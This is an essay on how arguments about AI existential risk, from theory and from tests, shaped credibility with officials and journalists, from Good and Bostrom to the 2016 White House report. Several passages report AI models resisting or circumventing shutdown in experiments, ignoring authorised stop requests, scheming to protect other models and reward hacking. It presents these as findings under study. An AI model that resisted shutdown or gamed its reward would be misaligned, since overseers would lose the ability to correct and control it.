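# How the framing of AI risk shaped its credibility with policymakers and journalists

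## What are the two kinds of argument, and how can credibility be observed?

Warnings that people might lose control of intelligent machines are about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell repeated the warning in 2014. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, recounts both episodes.

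The framing of a warning about AI risk is the choice of how to present the danger, what evidence to offer and what to compare the danger with. These warnings have relied mostly on two kinds of argument. An argument from theory is about what a sufficiently capable machine would probably do, whether or not anyone has built one. An argument from tests is based on what a particular model did under stated conditions, and how often.

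The gravest warnings are about existential risk, which *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines as a threat of premature human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A disaster that humanity survives can therefore qualify if that potential is never recovered.

### The argument from theory

The first step concerns ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His definition doesn't specify how such a machine would work.

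The next argument concerns self-improvement. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every such activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, in a runaway process that Good called an "intelligence explosion". Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted that passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Good's term describes a proposed mechanism, while Vinge used "singularity" for a supposed moment in history when our existing models of the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

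The third step is that developers train a system towards a goal they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Brookings gives the example of a program that was rewarded for points in a computer racing game and went round in circles collecting them without finishing the race. Bengio and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot.

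Finally, a machine will usually do worse at its goal if someone corrects it by switching it off or reprogramming it. Staying in operation therefore helps with almost any goal, including a harmless one. Philosophers call such a subgoal instrumentally convergent. In Bostrom's well-known example, a superintelligence assigned to make paper clips fights the people who try to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paper clips.

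The case for AI risk can be made without an intelligence explosion, the part that sounds most like science fiction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes it in six premises. They are that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents; they will have strong incentives to do so; safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; some unsafe ones will seek power over people; this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity; and that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and at the time put the chance of all six holding at about 5 per cent. Even if each premise had a 60 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all six would have less than a 5 per cent chance of holding together. A sceptic can lower the total by disputing any one premise, and an advocate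 can answer that 5 per cent is a high risk when all of humanity is at stake.

### The argument from tests

Some tests are capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that matters for risk, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Others record what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the second kind. The researchers took recordings of AI agents (models that work through long tasks using software tools) partway through programming jobs, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what each model did next. The models could also check that the request came from an authorised operator.

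Seven models each received six versions of the request at ten points in each of 150 jobs, for a total of 63,000 trials. On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7 per cent of trials on the second set, while four of the seven models always complied in the developer sessions.

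Listeners don't need a view about superintelligence to follow this evidence. But on its own, it supports only the conclusion that some current models sometimes continue a programming task after an authorised person has told them to stop.

### One worry, argued both ways

The claim that AI systems would resist being switched off is the clearest place to compare the two kinds of argument, because advocates have used both to defend it. Thorstad (2026) sets out each argument as numbered premises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

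In the theoretical version of the argument, preserving itself improves an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so agents with such goals are likely to pursue self-preservation and therefore to avoid shutdown. A listener has to accept that future systems will behave as if they pursue goals, and that what would help a goal predicts what an agent will do. Thorstad finds gaps in this argument. An agent may have several goals at once, and respect for human wishes could outweigh self-preservation. Many goals would also suffer badly in an existential catastrophe, so an argument about ordinary situations does not automatically apply to a catastrophic one.

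Some advocates have tried to close such gaps with mathematics. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that can influence its own off-button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it if the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent could care about the tampering. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which takes the worry seriously, concedes that nobody yet has a satisfactory formal argument for the general claim that agents converge on power as a goal.

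To refute the argument from theory, a critic has to show that a premise is false or that a step does not follow. Pointing to a well-behaved model is not enough. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that present tests do not disconfirm the theory, since the behaviour might appear only in more capable systems. That is a fair reply, but it leaves an official with very little to check before those systems arrive.

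Thorstad's version of the argument from tests begins with evidence that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second claim, inferred from the first, is that some future systems will too, unless developers intervene. The third is that some will resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe. Few people dispute the first two claims, but accepting the third requires a large inference.

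A critic of the test version can rerun the experiment. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less in the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, then tested its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in the same setting. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. The researchers concluded that the model had been trying to finish what it took to be its main task.

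Later work by Biyani and colleagues partly supports that reading. When they removed the means of checking who had sent the request, the rate at which Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply rose from zero to 23 per cent on one set of tasks. A headline that gave only one of these figures would mislead. But confusion about authority cannot explain every failure, because 60.8 per cent of those in the developer sessions came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine.

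Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of this and related behaviours, covering models released up to mid-2025, and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". They meant that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, and were not estimating a probability. None of the studies did well on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to stage a realistic test of the most dangerous behaviours. Advocates therefore still need the theory to argue that a coding agent that keeps typing points to a threat to civilisation.

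Many advocates used both kinds of argument, so the distinction classifies arguments far better than it classifies people. Thornley, who proved the theorem, is also one of the researchers behind the 63,000 trials. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation long associated with the argument from theory, appeals to recent progress in machine learning. The cautious review of 19 studies has a lead author from the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

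### Four signs of credibility

Policy credibility is the degree to which officials and legislators treat a concern as a sound basis for decisions. Nobody can directly observe what a minister thinks, but the actions of ministers, legislators and editors provide four useful kinds of evidence.

One sign of credibility is coverage in which a journalist examines the evidence for a claim instead of using the claim to liven up a story. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) does this. It describes experiments in which models interfered with the shutdown of other models, and also reports Google DeepMind's finding that a model's scheming to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing without prompts that stressed its goal. Counting articles is a poorer measure. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, cites earlier research in which 47 per cent of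 articles about AI explicitly addressed risks, but those risks were cybercrime, disinformation, surveillance and biased data, so a rise in that number would not measure coverage of extinction.

Invitations to advise or testify are another sign of credibility. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. An invitation shows that someone in office thought a person was worth hearing, but it doesn't show that they agreed.

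Official documents give firmer evidence, because governments have to stand by the wording. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with its AI Act, lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Companies' own rulebooks are a borderline case. They show how far the worry about loss of control spread within the industry, but companies are not policymakers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) records that Microsoft AI published a draft code in September 2026 under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, and that Anthropic's rules already forbade resistance to shutdown.

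The last sign of credibility is money, institutions or law. One example is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that also provides the secretariat for the international report. Thorstad notes that existential risk concerns have also motivated legislation, citing a 2022 US Senate bill on global catastrophic risk and a 2024 California bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A bill is weaker evidence than a statute because a single legislator can introduce one.

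These signs may not appear together. A newspaper can easily print an alarming claim, whereas passing a law takes time and can lose its sponsors allies and sometimes donors, so a claim can get prominent coverage for years without anyone acting on it. Governments can also disagree with one another. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that policymakers were inclined to dismiss existential concerns as overblown and speculative, and had moved away from them at that year's summit in Paris. This was one institute's impression, not a count of speeches or votes. It may have been right about the general mood, but it did not account for the EU's code, which dates from the same year and lists loss of control as a risk.

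### Why the effect of framing is hard to isolate

None of the four signs shows whether a warning is correct. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others think it could end in human extinction. A warning's credibility can also be predictably too low. Uuk and colleagues point out that loss of control may look less well supported than a risk with simpler causes, even when the danger is comparable. Bostrom argued long before that a risk does not become negligible because nobody can put a precise probability on it. A striking test result can have the opposite effect and persuade people of more than it supports, as the experiments with reworded shutdown instructions suggest.

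It is also hard to tell what caused a change in credibility. Between Hawking's warning in 2014 and the 2023 statement, which set extinction beside pandemics and nuclear war, the framing changed, but more people had also joined in the warning and the technology had changed greatly. The technology continued to change after 2023. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. An official who came to accept the argument in those years might have been responding to any of these changes.

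News coverage has the same problem. *Setting the AI Agenda* cites research that found coverage of generative AI spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates, so a new framing often reached readers in the same week as a new model. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) treats the political leaning of news outlets as an influence on how their readers see AI risk, which means that the same framing may also fare differently with two audiences for reasons unrelated to its merits.

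*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts: one from MIRI, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to speed up, and one from a research institute concerned with present harms such as bias and surveillance. It identifies what each text assumes about the future and who should govern it. This kind of close reading can't show whether any official changed course after reading one of the texts.

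Better evidence comes from cases where either the speaker and audience or the wording stays the same. If one speaker makes both arguments to the same committee in the same month, a difference in the response is probably due partly to framing. When the same words get a different response years later, something other than framing must be the cause. Good's passage about the intelligence explosion is close to the second kind of case. Vinge quoted it at a space-technology symposium in 1993, and Brookings quoted it for readers in Washington in 2025.

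## How did the singularity and the simulation argument become attached to AI risk?

In the early 2000s, the people most worried about machines escaping human control tended to work outside AI. The field's confidence had collapsed several times, and its researchers had largely given up on building a whole mind and turned to separate abilities such as vision and speech. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) argues that this retreat left outsiders free to imagine what a complete artificial mind would do.

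Many of the outsiders were transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from disease, ageing and death. In the 1990s they met in an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation. They discussed superintelligence there, alongside uploading minds into computers and colonising space. Bostrom joined the group in 1996 and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association a year later.

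Eliezer Yudkowsky had also belonged to the group. In 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the organisation's present name. In 2005 the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. That year the inventor Ray Kurzweil also published *The Singularity Is Near*, a best-seller that predicted that people would merge with machines. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012.

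By then "singularity" covered both a hopeful prophecy and a warning. The Singularity Institute argued that an intelligence explosion could bring unprecedented well-being if the machines had stable, beneficial goals. The worry was that they might not. The institute quoted a 2010 New York Times article by the technologist Jaron Lanier to show how far such ideas had spread. Lanier wrote that they guided many influential people in Silicon Valley, but he did not share them himself. Five years later he told Khatchadourian that people thought the debate was about technology, "but it is really about religion".

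### What AI researchers made of it in 2009

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and asked it to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the subject. The AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had been friendly with I. J. Good. He told Khatchadourian that Good called many of his own ideas "partly baked", and that outsiders were now studying Good's paper on the intelligence explosion like a Bible. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975.

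Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They described "radical" views ranging from Kurzweil's utopia to novels and films about runaway robots. The group studying these questions suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were, and turning attention to shorter-term problems. Some panellists thought non-experts had created a sense of urgency, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name as an example.

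The panel's members did agree that research on checking how complex systems behave would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". David McAllester, who led the long-term group, told Khatchadourian that claiming to be 99 per cent certain of being safe for fifty years felt "like hubris". *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study's origins to the panel.

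In the slide presentation *Intelligence Explosion*, Bart Selman of Cornell University, the other chair, later recalled that warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. Five years on, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. This let researchers use planning and reasoning methods that had long lacked any contact with the world. Selman's account is one participant's recollection, not a survey, but he attributed the change in opinion to progress in the technology, and Good's argument had not changed in the meantime.

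### A new name and a best-selling book

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it had sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two. Without that explanation, the change looks like an attempt to drop an embarrassing word.

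Respectability played some part. When MIRI tested possible names, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute was also handing over its public events and rationality training to concentrate on technical research. Timelines Wiki credits Luke Muehlhauser, the director from 2011 to 2015, with improving the institute's professionalism and its relations with AI researchers.

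Bostrom had a similar problem. He told Khatchadourian that the subject had "been occupied by cranks", and that academics stayed away for fear of being mistaken for cranks too. He responded with *Superintelligence* (2014), a dense book that applied the methods of academic philosophy to ideas from the transhumanist fringe. It set out the argument from theory at length and urged people to start working on the problem well in advance. Bostrom wrote that no part of the argument depended on a breakthrough being near.

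The book became a New York Times best-seller. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates also recommended it. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it for the journal Futures. In *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence disagreed with much of the book but thought he ought to respond because it had influenced politicians and business leaders as well as scientists. He did not name any decision that it had changed.

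Publicity also revived the older associations. Khatchadourian's profile covered the intelligence explosion alongside Bostrom's hopes of escaping death, his blended vegetable lunches and his institute's conversations about the best structure for a space empire. Khatchadourian treated the argument carefully and gave critics plenty of room, but he presented the case for AI risk as part of the life story of an unusual man.

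### Famous names and the problem of expertise

Hawking, Tegmark and Russell wrote in 2014 that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect "on whether it can be controlled at all". IBTimes UK reported that Hawking also warned that thinking machines could end the human race. Musk compared careless AI development to "summoning the demon". According to *The Future And Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2016 article by a HuffPost contributor, he shocked many people by ranking AI as a greater threat than nuclear war and climate change.

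These warnings fit in a headline but left out most of the reasoning. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, December 2014), two advocates tried to correct the resulting misunderstandings. They did not expect human-level AI within two decades, and their estimates were later than those AI scientists typically gave. They wanted work to start early because they thought a solution might also take decades. They feared that a machine might wipe out humanity as a side effect of doing something else, not that it would "wake up" and turn on people. Khatchadourian found that the argument had taken place mostly on blogs and in the popular press, where headlines promised either doom or a reprieve.

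In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a much milder open letter. It asked researchers to work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable, and on avoiding its pitfalls. Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed it. By the end of the year Gizmodo Australia was describing the letter as a warning that AI could escape control and become an apocalyptic threat, although it added that the signatories wanted responsible oversight so that society would benefit.

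The famous signatories also gave critics a new objection. In May 2015 the technology writer Ramez Naam pointed out in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. He quoted an AI researcher, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who said that the dystopian view confused intelligence with autonomy. The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* with a list of prominent researchers who did take the risk seriously. He complained that sceptics used to say that only cranks on the internet believed in the risk, and now that celebrities had joined in, they said that no real expert did.

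### The "Luddite" award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, gives an annual Luddite Award for what it considers the worst opposition to technology. The award is named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse in December 2015, and its president, Robert Atkinson, urged policymakers to recognise the pattern and stand up for innovation. ITIF (2016) announced in January that the alarmists had won with 27 per cent of a public vote on ten nominees. Anyone could vote, so the figure does not measure public opinion.

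Atkinson objected to how AI risk was framed, arguing that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frightened policymakers and the public and could reduce support for research. He did not personally call Musk or Hawking a Luddite, and he conceded that hardly anyone put more money into AI research, including safety research, than Musk. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, in the computing publication ACM Ubiquity, called the prize dumb and argued that not all innovation is good.

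ITIF's later work suggests that a more down-to-earth warning would not have satisfied it. *“It’s Going To Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, which ITIF published in June 2016, listed five supposed myths. They included extermination by machines, but also the loss of privacy and the danger that AI would enable bias and abuse, neither of which requires a superintelligence. ITIF compared AI systems to shovels and tractors. It objected to anything that might lead the government to slow AI down, and "science fiction" was a convenient label for the claim that was easiest to attack.

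The report is also evidence that the warnings were gaining acceptance. ITIF feared that they were close to being "accepted as truth" and that policymakers might then hold the technology back. A few weeks later Atkinson repeated the case in HuffPost's *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, timed for a White House discussion of AI that week, and lamented that the public took "sci-fi claims" seriously. In January 2018 ITIF cited its report in testimony to a California state commission, so the ridicule reached officials directly, though this doesn't show whether it changed their minds.

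### What did AI researchers believe?

Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel, tried to settle the argument about expertise with a survey. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour for people with long records in the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. Eighty fellows replied, or 41 per cent:

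| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Later than that | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the figures in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, a category that included 92.5 per cent of the replies.

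The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the survey had asked only about timing, not about any threat. Russell, one of the respondents, had chosen "more than 25 years" and was astonished to be counted among those who saw no danger. He and Dafoe pointed out that the same numbers would support a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also objected to the idea that people need not worry yet about a danger that is decades away, since the same reasoning would apply to climate change.

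Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey, reported by Bostrom, of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered thought there was at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", a category that included existential catastrophe. This question was at least about harm, but the figure combines somewhat bad outcomes with extinction, so it can't show how many researchers feared extinction.

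Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. He added that he had become somewhat less worried about this since the White House published its report on AI in October. He and his critics still disagreed about the risk itself, but much of the public quarrel had been over whether superintelligence was about to arrive, which Bostrom had never claimed.

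### The simulation argument

The idea that we may be living in a computer simulation came into the discussion by another route. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, drafted the argument thirteen years before *Superintelligence* and published it in a philosophy journal in 2003. He argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

- Civilisations like ours almost always die out before they become technologically mature.
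- Almost no mature civilisation chooses to run detailed simulations of its own ancestors.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Bostrom calls a mature civilisation "posthuman" and assumes that it would have enormous computing power. He also assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. The fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

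f_sim = f_p·f_I·N_I / (f_p·f_I·N_I + 1)

Here f_p is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations and able to do so, and N_I is the average number of simulations an interested civilisation runs. Suppose that an average civilisation has H people before it becomes posthuman and that each simulation contains about as many. Then for every H people in the original history there are f_p·f_I·N_I·H simulated people. Dividing the number of simulated people by the total number of people cancels H and gives the formula, in which the 1 stands for the original history.

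Suppose that one civilisation in ten survives, one in ten of the survivors is interested in running simulations, and each of those runs 1,000. Then f_p and f_I are both 0.1, N_I is 1,000, and their product is 10. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is 10 divided by 11, or about 0.91. Bostrom expected N_I to be far larger than 1,000, which would push the fraction towards 1 unless f_p or f_I were almost zero. An f_p close to zero means that nearly every civilisation dies out early, and an f_I close to zero means that almost no surviving civilisation wants to run simulations. If neither is true, almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, and we have no grounds for thinking that we are an exception.

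Bostrom's popular version, *The Simulation Argument*, states that it doesn't try to show that we live in a simulation, although people often report the argument that way, and that it can't tell us which of the propositions is true. He aimed his draft at fellow transhumanists. He argued that anyone who thinks there is a significant chance that our descendants will run such simulations must also accept that we are probably in one.

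None of this is a premise of the case for AI risk. Carlsmith's six premises concern what people will build, how it will behave and what would follow, and a reader can accept or reject all of them whatever they think of the simulation argument. The argument from theory doesn't need simulated people to make extinction matter either, because the stakes are already high with the people now alive. Bostrom sometimes included trillions of future digital minds when he calculated how much would be lost through extinction, which may help explain why readers conflated the two subjects. Including those minds raises the stakes but doesn't affect how likely the catastrophe is.

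The two arguments do connect through f_p, the fraction of civilisations that survive to maturity. If AI, or anything else, destroys nearly every civilisation before it matures, few are left to run simulations. If only one in 10,000 survives and the other numbers stay the same, the simulated fraction drops from 91 per cent to about 1 per cent. One therefore has less reason to believe in the simulation if one thinks civilisations in general are likely to go extinct.

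The simulation argument and AI risk became connected in public because the same people talked about both. Bostrom was the best-known writer on both subjects. In June 2016 Musk told a technology conference in California that the odds of our living in unsimulated reality were one in billions, and he discussed the dangers of AI in the same interview. A journalist writing about either man could draw on both topics, and the simulation was usually the more entertaining one.

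### Did the association cost credibility with officials?

There is little evidence that the simulation argument became attached to AI risk. The clearest example comes from Ryan Calo, a law professor who hosted the first White House workshop on AI policy, according to Slashdot's *Why AI Won't Take Over The Earth*. In a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a 2017 essay meant to inform policymakers, Calo argued that Bostrom's two best-known ideas conflict. He reasoned that if AI kills everyone, our descendants can't have built a simulation for us to live in, so Bostrom must be "wrong about something".

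Calo's joke depends on misreading Bostrom as arguing that we probably live in a simulation. Bostrom lists three possibilities, the first of which is early extinction, so there is no contradiction in taking both ideas seriously. But the footnote shows how the association could work in practice, because a reader who had never opened either text would think that the main theorist of AI risk held absurd and inconsistent beliefs.

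Even Calo mentioned this only in passing. His main reasons were that nothing in current research pointed towards human-level AI, that the loudest warnings came from people without experience in the field, and that attention to a remote threat would distract policymakers from present harms. He also acknowledged that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserves some thought. The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win* repeated his point about lack of training.

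There is some evidence, however, that the simulation argument did not put all policymakers off Bostrom. Khatchadourian reports that by 2015 Bostrom was giving talks to audiences that included a presidential commission in Washington. The argument had been in print for twelve years by then.

The singularity did more visible damage, at least among the experts officials would naturally consult. The AAAI panel discussed loss of control together with Kurzweil and robot films, and found all of it unlikely. Lanier called the whole subject a religion. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski developed that comparison into something closer to an argument. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) summarises his point that people have often believed the world was about to be transformed, that they have nearly always been wrong, and that many of them harmed themselves by acting on the belief.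 This record can't refute any particular premise about AI, but it is a sensible starting point for an official with no time to examine the premises. Leading AI researchers had also proposed in 2009 telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

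## Why did governments set superintelligence aside before 2023?

The White House and a House of Commons committee each began looking into AI in the spring of 2016, after two years of warnings from Musk and argument over Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Both reports are dated 12 October 2016. A House of Lords committee published a third in April 2018. All three had heard that machines might one day escape human control, but decided that other matters deserved more attention. The association with science fiction was part of the reason, but not the main one they gave.

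### What the White House decided

The Obama administration set out its view in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council could draw on five public workshops and 161 written responses to a request for information. The report distinguished "narrow AI", which handles a particular kind of task such as translation, from "general AI", its term for AGI.

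The passage on superintelligence is less than a page long. In it, the council described the intelligence explosion, which it also called the "singularity". It wrote that if the resulting machines controlled many critical systems, people would lose control of their destiny at best and be "extinct at worst". Although the council then set extinction aside, the passage disproves the later claim that US government documents of 2016 never mentioned such outcomes.

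The 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* noted that superintelligent machines escaping human control had long been a subject of science fiction, and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to the scenario. It contrasted this with a "more positive view", which it said many researchers held, of intelligent machines as helpers and teammates. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

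The council's first reason was that general AI was at least decades away, a view it shared with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts. The covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years (before 2036). In a footnote, the council noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but that it took four decades. The council also warned against assuming that a machine good at one task will soon be good at everything.

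The evidence did not fully support this conclusion. In the same footnote, the council gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. Elsewhere it cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, which was 24 years away and so just about fits "decades". But the council also cited a review of fifty years of technology forecasts, in which predictions more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who was sure that superintelligence was coming or that it was decades off.

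### Would the right policies have been the same?

The council's second, more unusual reason was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

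Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning a dominance argument. If a policy is best whether or not the fears are justified, an official can adopt it without estimating how likely they are to be justified. This was very convenient for a government whose advisers disagreed about that likelihood.

The government's position also matched what people worried about superintelligence were asking for. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints extracts from the responses to the White House's request. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, recommended technical research on safety and control and advised against broad regulation. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four research topics, and the Future of Life Institute wanted more money for safety research. MIRI called the council's report "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI reasonable. If the advocates had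 fully persuaded the government, it might have spent more on safety research, but they had not proposed a law for it to pass.

The claim holds up less well on spending. The council wanted a steady increase in AI research of all kinds, and it quoted Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. A general increase makes sense if the fears are unfounded, but if they are justified, it matters a great deal whether research on controlling AI grows faster than research on making it more capable, and a general increase would not ensure that.

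The more serious problem is that the argument depends on having enough warning. The National Science and Technology Council recommended that officials watch for milestones on the way to general AI, at home and abroad, and that companies tell the government when one was near. Researchers had suggested three kinds of milestone: a single system beginning to handle broader and less structured tasks, one method replacing several separate ones, or a solution to a specific problem such as transfer learning, which means using what a machine has learned in one task to learn another quickly. But none of the 23 recommendations in the council's report specifies what the government should do once a milestone is reached. The council also foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make monitoring harder.

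Officials who watch for milestones will have time to respond if machines improve gradually, but they might have very little in an intelligence explosion. The council thought such an explosion was far from certain and that gradual improvement was also plausible. So the same policies are right in both cases only if one has already ruled out the fastest version of the danger, which worried people most.

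Barack Obama made the same assumption when Wired asked him about AI risk and Bostrom's book. According to MIRI, he said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence on the horizon. If it took three decades or five, he said, later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out". He said he had spoken to people like Musk, and he understood the argument well enough to propose a precaution, but he did not think it called for anything more.

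### The cleaning robot

Twenty-five pages after setting superintelligence aside, the council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published that June by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. They came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had spoken at the White House workshop on safety and control. The paper uses the example of a robot that cleans buildings, and describes five ways in which it could go wrong:

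- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designers can't list everything it should leave alone.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess could switch off its own vision, or cover the mess with something it can't see through.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. It can't ask someone about every object, so it has to learn the right behaviour from occasional checks.
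- **Safe exploration.** The robot learns by trying things out. It can safely experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

Much of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is the argument from theory on a smaller scale, and the worst outcome in its examples is an accident with a mop. In the paper's terms, the program that circled a racecourse collecting points was reward hacking, and the agent that went back to where the coin used to be failed to cope with a distributional shift. A robot that blinds itself to protect its score is similar to a machine that disables its off-switch to protect its goal.

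The National Science and Technology Council treated these as real problems on which researchers were making slow progress. It recommended that AI specialists and safety professionals work towards a mature field of "AI safety engineering", and said they could learn from people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants. It also wrote that developers should not deploy a system unless they can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable, a demanding rule that would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a cleaning robot.

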